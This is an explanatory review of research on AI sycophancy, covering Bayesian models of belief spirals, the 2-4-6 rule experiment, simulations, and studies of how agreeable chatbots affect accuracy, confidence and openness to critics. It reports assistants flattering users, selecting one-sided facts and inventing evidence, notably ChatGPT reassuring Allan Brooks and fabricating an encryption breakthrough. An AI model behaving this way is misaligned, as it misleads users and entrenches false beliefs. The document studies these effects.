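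Researchers had a small model answer each true-or-false question 64 times and also predict how people would answer it. They trained it with a reward called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which favors answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If the model repeats the user's opinion in every reply and confidently predicts that the other replies will match, it gets no reward. After training, the share of answers that changed when a user's opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The method counts identical answers, so it can't be applied directly to an assistant's comments on an essay, where no two replies are the same.

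## Following beliefs through a long conversation

A single approving reply that raises a user's confidence from 50% to 60% does little damage. But people can discuss an idea with an assistant for hours, and each reply affects what they believe and write next, which in turn affects the following reply. Two papers from February 2026 use Bayes' rule to model how beliefs change through this feedback. In both, users apply the rule without error and don't want flattery, yet many of them become certain of something false.

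### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. A user has seen some initial evidence and tells the assistant their hypothesis. An impartial assistant ignores the hypothesis and supplies examples from the world. As these accumulate, the user comes to favor the hypothesis that predicts them best, which is the true one if the user is considering it. A sycophantic assistant supplies the examples you would expect if the user's hypothesis were true. For example, someone who thinks the printing press caused the Reformation might hear only about towns that had a busy printer before Protestant preaching began, and mistake them for a representative sample.

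Batista and Griffiths prove that this leaves the average belief of many such users exactly where it was. Write d₀ for the initial evidence, h for any hypothesis, h* for the one the user names and d₁ for the assistant's example. The proof assumes that users name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that someone who is 60% confident in a hypothesis names it 60% of the time. The assistant then draws d₁ from the examples that h* would produce. Across all users, a given example therefore turns up with probability

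Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀), summed over every h*

A user who takes the example for a fair sample of the world applies Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀), summed over every h′

To get the average new belief, we multiply the second line by the first and add up the results for all possible examples. The two sums are the same, so they cancel in each product, leaving p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀). Since the probabilities of all the examples under h add up to 1, the total is p(h | d₀), the belief users started with.

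Suppose 100 users are 60% confident in hypothesis A and 40% confident in B. A would produce examples of type *a* 80% of the time and type *b* 20% of the time, and B would do the reverse. Sixty users name A, of whom 48 get an *a* and 12 get a *b*. Forty name B, of whom 8 get an *a* and 32 get a *b*. By Bayes' rule, the 56 users who saw an *a* are now 86% confident in A, and the 44 who saw a *b* are 27% confident in A. Average confidence in A is still 60%, whichever hypothesis is true.

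After many more rounds, about 60 of the users will be nearly certain of A and about 40 nearly certain of B. This happens whether they keep the hypothesis they first named or choose again each round based on their current belief. Both parts of the result can therefore hold, because each user grows surer while the changes in belief balance out across the group. If B is true, 60 people have become nearly certain of a falsehood, and the other 40 have become nearly certain of the truth without new evidence.

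The examples also give the users no reason to be suspicious. Before the first round, each user would have expected an *a* with 56% probability, and 56 of the 100 got one.

The fixed average depends on the assumption about how users choose which hypothesis to name. If all 100 users named the one they found more likely, which is A, their average confidence in it would rise from 60% to 74% after one round, even if A were false. The growth in individual certainty doesn't depend on that assumption.

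### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. People see three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and try to discover the rule they follow. They tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" tries 8-10-12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so these tests seemed to confirm guesses that were too narrow. In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 presented the sequences.

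All 557 participants began with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. They therefore saw only two more sequences before giving their final answer. That answer counted as correct only if it gave evenness as the sole requirement. The five groups differed in the instructions the assistant received.

| Group | What the assistant had to do | Participants who found the rule |
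|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Present sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Present sequences that obey the rule but contradict the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Present sequences that fit both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
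| Default GPT | Run the game, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and by 5.4 in the group using the default assistant, although 94% of the default group were wrong. Average confidence fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and by 56.8 in the random group. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they lowered their confidence because they had seen their guesses fail.

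The gap in discovery between the random and default groups is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 34 percentage points, but this comparison was exploratory. The planned comparisons gave weaker results. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.143), and the default group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Contradicting a guess may help less than one would expect because the next guess can be nearly as narrow. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "increases by the same amount each time". A sequence such as 14-2-8 would have ruled out every guess that required the numbers to increase.

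The results for confidence are stronger. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 in the disconfirming group.

In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the people who left were mostly those who were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But this could explain only a small part of the gap. Even if none of the people who left would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. And even if their confidence hadn't changed at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

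It is less clear whether the default assistant was sycophantic. A language model that has just seen 2-4-6 may produce 8-10-12 by continuing the pattern, whatever the user has guessed. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible causes besides training on approval. For example, the model may treat a request for help as a request to verify the guess, or favor examples consistent with what the user has said. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes. Users who see only narrow examples are misled whatever the cause, but keeping their guess to themselves would help only if the assistant was responding to it.

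People in the agreeable group found the rule about twice as often as those in the default group, which weakly suggests that something other than praise kept people from finding it. But each group had roughly 100 people, so the difference amounts to about six people.

The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and the participants had no stake in the answer. People hold political opinions and their own theories more firmly, so two examples might move them less. But Batista and Griffiths suggest the effect could be stronger on such subjects, because makers train models heavily to avoid giving offense.

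### A conversation simulated reply by reply

Chandra and colleagues simulate a much longer exchange, in which the assistant is sycophantic only some of the time. In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and the truth is that they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are safe says so in 70% of rounds and voices the opposite worry in the rest.
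2. The assistant privately collects some pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. The assistant reports one piece. With probability 1 − π, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

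The assistant supports the user's latest opinion, even if it supported the opposite one turn earlier. It isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular.

In the simulations, users start with 50% confidence in each of two views, one true and one false, and the assistant collects two pieces of evidence per round. Each piece favors the true view with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the false view at any point.

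A naive user assumes that every report is impartial. To this user, a report favoring the false view has a probability of 3/5 if that view is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 3/2. A report favoring the true view multiplies them by 2/3 and cancels one of the others. All that matters, then, is how many more reports favor the false view than the true one. From even odds, a surplus of 12 gives

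(3/2)¹² ≈ 130

Odds of 130 to 1 amount to 99.2% confidence. A surplus of 11 gives 98.9%, just below the threshold. Although each report is weak evidence, a naive user needs only a dozen to become almost certain.

With an impartial assistant, such a surplus is unlikely, because the evidence tends to favor the truth. The chance that it ever occurs, however long the conversation, is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy raises that chance by making the evidence depend on the user's belief. If p is the user's current confidence in the false view, the next report favors that view with probability

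πp + (1 − π) × 2/5

At π = 0.8, this exceeds one half when p is above 52.5%. Above this tipping point, the average reply moves the user further toward the false view, so they state it more often and receive more support for it. The tipping point is 60% at π = 0.5 and 90% at π = 0.2. When π is below 1/6, there is no tipping point, and the user becomes convinced of the falsehood only through an unlucky run of reports.

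In the simulations, the share of naive users who spiraled rose from nearly zero at π = 0 to one half at π = 1. Even at π = 0.1, the share was significantly higher than with an impartial assistant. At π = 1, the assistant's reports contain no information about the world, so half the users become certain of the truth and the other half become certain of the falsehood. Their average belief stays at 50%, as the average stayed at 60% in the example with hypotheses A and B.

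Chandra and colleagues also simulated an assistant that invents claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic assistant did at every rate above zero. A random invention may push the user toward the false view, but nothing then reinforces the push. The harm therefore comes partly from how the assistant responds to the user's opinion, not just from false claims.

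### Truthful assistants and informed users

An assistant that never invents anything can still cause spirals. The researchers tested a factual sycophant, which reports whichever of the two true pieces of evidence better supports the user's opinion. Among naive users, spirals became less common but still increased with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1.

When the user states the false view, the factual sycophant can find support for it in at least one of two pieces of evidence 64% of the time (1 − (3/5)²). An impartial assistant would report a supporting piece 40% of the time, and one that is free to invent evidence could do so every time. With ten pieces to choose from, the factual sycophant could find a supporting one more than 99% of the time. Assistants know thousands of facts about a subject like the Reformation, so the simulation probably understates how well they could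 support a mistaken thesis without inventing anything.

The second remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The informed user in the simulation knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often (π). They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, then use the replies to estimate both π and the truth. Informing users made spirals much rarer, though they were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6 upward.

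An extremely sycophantic assistant is easy to detect. It reports something reassuring when the user says that vaccines are safe and something alarming when the user voices a worry. The user soon concludes that the replies contain little information and stays near 50%. A moderately sycophantic assistant contradicts the user more often, so the user correctly infers that its reports contain some information and gives them some weight. This usually leads the user to the truth, but occasionally a run of automatic agreements looks like a run of good evidence. By the formula for a single agreement, a user who knew that π was 0.5 would multiply the odds by only 8/7 instead of 3/2 for each agreement, but 35 agreements in a row would still bring them to 99%.

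Informed users face a small but real danger. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and correctly understands how the evidence arises has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident in a falsehood. The informed user understands everything except the value of π, so this limit applies to their average risk over all values of π. A naive user's risk can reach 50%. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulations and found that at a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded, compared with almost no informed users.

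Chandra and colleagues claim in their title that spiraling occurs even in ideal Bayesians. This describes naive users better than informed ones, and even naive users are ideal only in how they calculate, because they are wrong about the assistant they are learning from. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies can make the added risk small, but they quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Real people who have read a warning label may also discount an assistant's agreement less carefully than the simulated user does.

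When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, spirals remained much rarer than among naive users, but the rate rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The factual sycophant misled informed users more often than the one that invented evidence. They suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than inventions. When the user states the false view, a factual sycophant with two pieces of evidence has nothing supportive to report in 36% of rounds. It then has to contradict the user, which makes it look honest.

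### The comparison with Bayesian persuasion

Someone who knows how a source selects its evidence can still be influenced by the selection. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she would acquit everyone.

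The prosecutor may choose how to investigate but must report the full result. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows this and correctly gives each of these 60 a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent. Her average estimate of the chance of guilt is still 30%, as Bayes' rule requires, yet she convicts 60% of the defendants.

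The judge believes only what the evidence supports, but she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that Bayes' rule fixes the average of a person's later beliefs but doesn't otherwise limit how they are distributed. Someone who controls the evidence can therefore push more of those beliefs past the point at which the person acts.

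The comparison with a prosecutor shows that knowing a source's strategy doesn't fully protect a listener, but the prosecutor resembles an agreeable assistant only loosely. The prosecutor has a fixed goal, whereas the simulated assistant supports whatever the user has just said. The prosecutor must also reveal everything the investigation finds, while a factual sycophant withholds some of the evidence.

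### What the simulations leave out

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user consults the assistant for 100 rounds and has no other source, such as a study or a doctor. Someone who stopped after 12 rounds could reach 99% confidence in the false view only if all 12 reports favored it. People who stop early run less risk of a spiral, but they also miss later evidence that might have corrected them.

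Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti add outside evidence in a later model, which they present in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026). If L is the logarithm of the user's odds on the false view, it changes over time according to

dL/dt = −Θ(L) + aL − kμ

Θ(L) pulls the user back toward their original leaning. The feedback strength a is how much the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The last term represents evidence, where μ is how authentic it is and k is how much weight the user gives it. Suppose the user has no original leaning and, left alone, would drift between the two views at rate r. Without evidence, their opinion returns to neutral if a is less than 2r. Above 2r, the neutral position is unstable, and the user settles into one of two entrenched views. Strong, authentic evidence can then bring a user back from the false view.

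This plausibly explains why a person's opinions can harden quickly and why mild counterevidence may then have no effect. But the tipping point follows from the equation that Ghosh and colleagues chose, and they didn't measure a or r in real people. They also assume that an informed user has almost no fondness for flattery, which removes the feedback, whereas the informed user simulated by Chandra and colleagues still faced a small risk.

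Other people also affect what a user believes. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes existing models for including only the user and the chatbot. It places users in a social network and examines whether a few well-connected, informed people, called "teachers", can stop false beliefs from spreading. It also describes a model by Gallacher in which the assistant's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral, whereas Chandra and colleagues keep sycophancy (π) constant throughout a conversation.

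Konigsberg follows the influence from the user to the next person they talk to. After ten rounds of conversation with someone who had used a fully sycophantic assistant, a naive listener's beliefs differed by about 10% from what they would otherwise have been. Informed users, who rarely became deluded, had 85% to 95% as much effect on the listener as naive users did. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance can protect people without protecting those around them.

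The effect may be less harmful than this conclusion suggests, because Konigsberg measures it against listeners whose partner had used an impartial assistant and so had usually learned the truth. An informed user who sensibly stays at 50% has nothing to pass on, and Konigsberg counts that loss of information as "contagion" even if the listener acquires no false belief.

The simulation also omits the assistant's memory of the conversation, so the assistant responds only to the user's latest opinion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) instead models how earlier messages affect the chance that the next one will endorse a delusion. It distinguishes four influences: the chatbot on the user, the user on the chatbot, and each of them on their own later messages. Each influence has its own strength and fades at its own rate. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages may keep supporting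 a belief after the user has begun to doubt it.

### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes the 300 hours of conversation that followed over 21 days. Brooks came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. The later reassurances added little evidence to the first, as is true of any repeated agreement within one conversation.

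Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's detection tools on more than 200 messages from the exchange. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that the chatbot agreed unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and praised Brooks as unique in 91%. These figures can't be used to estimate π for ordinary users, since Adler chose a conversation that had gone badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, but this figure has the same limitation, since the chats came from 19 people who reported psychological harm.

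ChatGPT also invented results, such as a successful attack on standard encryption, so it resembled the inventing assistant in the simulations more than the factual sycophant. Unlike the assistants in the simulations, it also reinterpreted the evidence Brooks received from outside. When the security experts he had written to didn't reply, it told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. When his brother thought Brooks was having delusions of grandeur, it argued that the brother was mistaken. Outside evidence can't correct a user's belief if the user relies on the assistant to interpret it.

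Sycophancy may not have been the only cause. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). The company has also acknowledged that safety features can degrade during longer chats, which is another reason to doubt that an assistant's sycophancy stays constant.

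Brooks finally stopped believing in his discovery with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to Milton, he asked leading questions the first time he tried it, and Gemini answered that he would be a modern-day Einstein if his theory was viable. Days later he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". The New York Times then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of his original conversation with ChatGPT and had each write the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had.

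## Checking whether a user's reasoning has got worse

Allan Brooks could eventually find out that he was wrong because his claim that his mathematics broke encryption could be tested. Someone who has spent a month discussing the printing press with an agreeable assistant has no such test. Their thesis may be as reasonable as it was at the start, but they may now hold it too confidently or have less patience with people who reject it. Controlled experiments on these effects since 2025 have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things and compare sycophantic assistants with different alternatives.

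### Six signs of worse reasoning

| Sign | What would count as worse | How an experiment can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | More wrong answers or poorer work | Questions with known answers, or graders who don't know which assistant a person used |
| Calibration | Being right less often than one's confidence implies | Confidence ratings compared with results |
| Extremity | A stronger view without better evidence for it | Distance from the middle of an agreement scale, before and after |
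| Willingness to revise | Keeping a view or full confidence in it after a good objection | Changes in opinion and confidence |
| Effort | Considering fewer alternatives or revising less | Edits, time spent, or self-rated engagement |
| Tolerance of disagreement | Less patience with people who object | Willingness to apologize, or to talk with opponents |

Only accuracy and calibration measure reasoning against the truth. The other signs need interpretation, because a person should become more certain after reading strong evidence and should not become less certain that the Earth is round. Becoming more confident in a view is a bad sign if the assistant would have supported the opposite view just as strongly.

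Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. For a yes-or-no question, one version squares the error in the probability a person gave to each answer and adds the two squares, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to the right answer scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and someone who gave 90% to the wrong one scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. A person who is right 60% of the time averages 0.48 if they say 60%, but 0.66 if they overstate their confidence and say 90%.

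Whether a user feels helped is a poor check, because people can feel helped by an unreliable assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one and three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy with the objective version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than people rated any of the others. Its average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

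Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have put its disagreements bluntly. Even so, the ratings would have been a poor guide to which assistant would stand by a correct answer. People's sense of having learned something may be a better guide, since participants in Hall and Hart's experiment reported learning more from the chatbot they liked less. But these reports also reflect how participants felt and don't measure what they learned.

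### Accuracy, calibration and effort

The clearest evidence of harm comes from beginners. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicts income level and one that predicts wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Every student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, so many brought misconceptions to the conversation.

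With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. Students included misconceptions in their questions about equally often with both chatbots and relied on both to a similar degree. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent about 47% of their time pursuing mistaken ideas that it had confirmed, versus 3% with the other.

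Bo and colleagues also had students rate 12 statements about the program, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after each repair. The researchers reversed signs so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, then averaged the ratings. Sycophancy lowered the final score by about 22 points, though by much less among students who often used chatbots. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. Students' confidence in their mistakes fell with the less sycophantic chatbot but stayed largely intact with the sycophantic one.

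Bo and colleagues describe this as a difference in calibration, but their score is less strict than the Brier score. A student who thinks a statement is probably true gets the highest expected score by rating it 100, however unsure they are. The result is therefore better described as a mix of accuracy and confidence.

The experiment also probably overstates what students would gain from a less sycophantic assistant outside the laboratory. A separate model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The less sycophantic one could therefore correct errors that an ordinary assistant might have missed. The experiment shows that sycophancy deprived students of useful corrections, but because no student worked without a chatbot, it doesn't show that those with the sycophantic one did worse than they would have alone.

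A much larger experiment found that people can become more accurate with a somewhat sycophantic assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after chatting for about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or after a similar chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot resembling ChatGPT reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small relative to how much people's answers varied.

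The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less and raised people's certainty by more, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. People who become more certain while gaining less accuracy are likely to be less well calibrated. The pattern was starker in the 2-4-6 experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where people's confidence rose even though most of them had the wrong rule.

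On simple work, sycophancy may make no difference to quality. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, then revise them after feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. An AI grader that didn't know which version each person had used scored the emails from 0 to 5. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers could rule out differences of much more than 0.2 points between the ordinary version and the others. This is good evidence about short emails, but a critic has more to find in an essay with a flawed argument.

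The signs of reduced effort are weaker. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words to each email, while those who used the mildly sycophantic version added about 7, but the extra words did not detectably improve the result. Bo's students said they were less engaged with the sycophantic chatbot and considered fewer alternatives with its help. This differs from cognitive offloading because the students formed their own hypotheses before asking for help, then put less effort into testing them once the chatbot had approved them.

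### Certainty and changes of mind

The best-known evidence that agreement makes people more extreme comes from political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, and *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty, talked to a chatbot, and rated both again. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, one with a version told to validate their perspective, and one with a version told to question it. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people discussing abortion, immigration and universal health care with a newer model, GPT-5.

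After brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots, participants held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The disagreeable chatbots made participants' attitudes less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same research more cautiously, saying that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes and that the specially instructed ones shifted them only sometimes. The experiments therefore show the effects a chatbot can have when told to flatter, which may be stronger than those most users encounter.

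Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot made people more moderate. They compared the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After the ordinary chat, they were 0.81 apart. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only 10. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between objective and subjective ones. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% thought the chats would push people further apart.

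The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the other 38% mattered more because people had tended to overlook them. Suppose an assistant offers six considerations for the user's view and four against. If the user had already thought of five of the supporting ones and none of the opposing ones, the reply gives them one new reason for their view and four against it. The more sycophantic version, with 77% of its considerations on the user's side, had no significant effect on the gap. A minority of opposing points can therefore help a lot, but the benefit disappears as the assistant leaves more of them out.

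Two simpler explanations for the moderation fit the data less well. One is the extra time to think that the chats gave people, but moderation was no greater in tasks where people took longer, and it depended on what the chatbot had said. The other is that the chats made answers more random, which can pull them toward the middle of a scale, but that should not have improved accuracy.

Naveed and Fain's results on opinions are often inconclusive. They had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants changed their rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version of the assistant they used. But this measure counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "neutral". Opinions moved away from neutral in 28.3% of discussions with the ordinary version and 19.0% of those with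 the objective one. The researchers don't report a test of this difference, so it only suggests that sycophancy affects the direction of change.

Users' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version of the assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary version, which suggests that a more independent assistant can prompt useful doubt. The evidence is thin because each version had only about 50 users, and the overall test for drops in confidence narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if agreement simply makes people more confident.

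The longest experiment found no general decline in openness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that approving it could do harm. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. It also did not make people more certain of their perspective or more likely to rate themselves above average.

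People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more certain than those who used the challenging one. These studies may disagree largely because they compare sycophantic assistants with different alternatives. Sycophantic assistants do clearly worse than assistants that correct or challenge the user, but often differ little from neutral ones. Much of the harm may therefore come from the lack of a helpful challenge, and less from the approval itself. Rathje's political experiments are the main evidence that approval can also cause harm by itself.

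### Patience with people who disagree

Critics can correct a user only if the user will listen, so an assistant could do harm by making other people's objections seem unreasonable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had condemned the person's conduct in all of them, but the models approved of it 51% of the time on average.

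Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who received approval rated themselves more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

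All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition and report that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The differences between conditions therefore combine the effects of approval and disapproval. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people whom the chatbot persuaded to doubt themselves may have been right.

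A later test suggests that approval alone has a smaller effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss a conflict once with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng measured different outcomes, feeling in the right and wanting to apologize, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Still, the null result makes it risky to attribute all of Cheng's effect to flattery.

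Ibrahim's team did find that sycophancy can change what people expect of each other. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic assistant were also a little less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral assistant), though they spent no less time with other people.

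These effects are small, and feeling less satisfied with a conversation isn't the same as rejecting criticism. Still, a person who feels they have talked enough about a thesis may not take it to a colleague who might object. The experiments did not observe participants arguing with a real critic, which would be a more direct test.

### The influence of selected facts

Users can easily recognize praise, but it seems to have little to do with how their beliefs change. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, 1,183 people talked to chatbots running on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some chatbots gave facts supporting one side of the subject, and others validated or disagreed with people without giving facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment.

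The other large experiments had similar results. Conlon and Schwardmann rated their chatbots' replies for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how a chat affected people's choices, and flattery was the worst. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies between warm and machine-like, but this made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. It also didn't matter whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

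If an assistant is a factual sycophant, asking it to stop giving compliments may make the conversation less enjoyable without making the user any less misled. Distrusting a friendly tone could even backfire if the user then trusts a dry reply that is equally one-sided.

A friendly assistant can also challenge a user's views. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 American adults talked with chatbots that opposed their most polarized political views. The conversations made those views less extreme. When the chatbot also practiced active listening, participants showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk with people with opposing opinions. An assistant can apparently make someone feel heard without agreeing with them, which may make that person more receptive to human critics.

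### Why agreement looks impartial

Participants in Rathje's experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng's participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their model was more objective were more influenced by its approval. The people most affected were therefore the least likely to look for a second opinion.

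The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear some of the relevant voices, often by accident, as when all their friends read the same newspaper. In an *echo chamber*, people have learned to distrust outsiders, so they may hear the other side and dismiss it. Exposure to the missing views can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members who have been warned about hostile critics see each criticism as proof that the warning was right.

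An agreeable assistant mainly keeps users from encountering views that differ from their own. People probably judge whether an account is biased by comparing it with what they already believe, so a reply that fits their beliefs will easily seem unbiased, whatever it leaves out.

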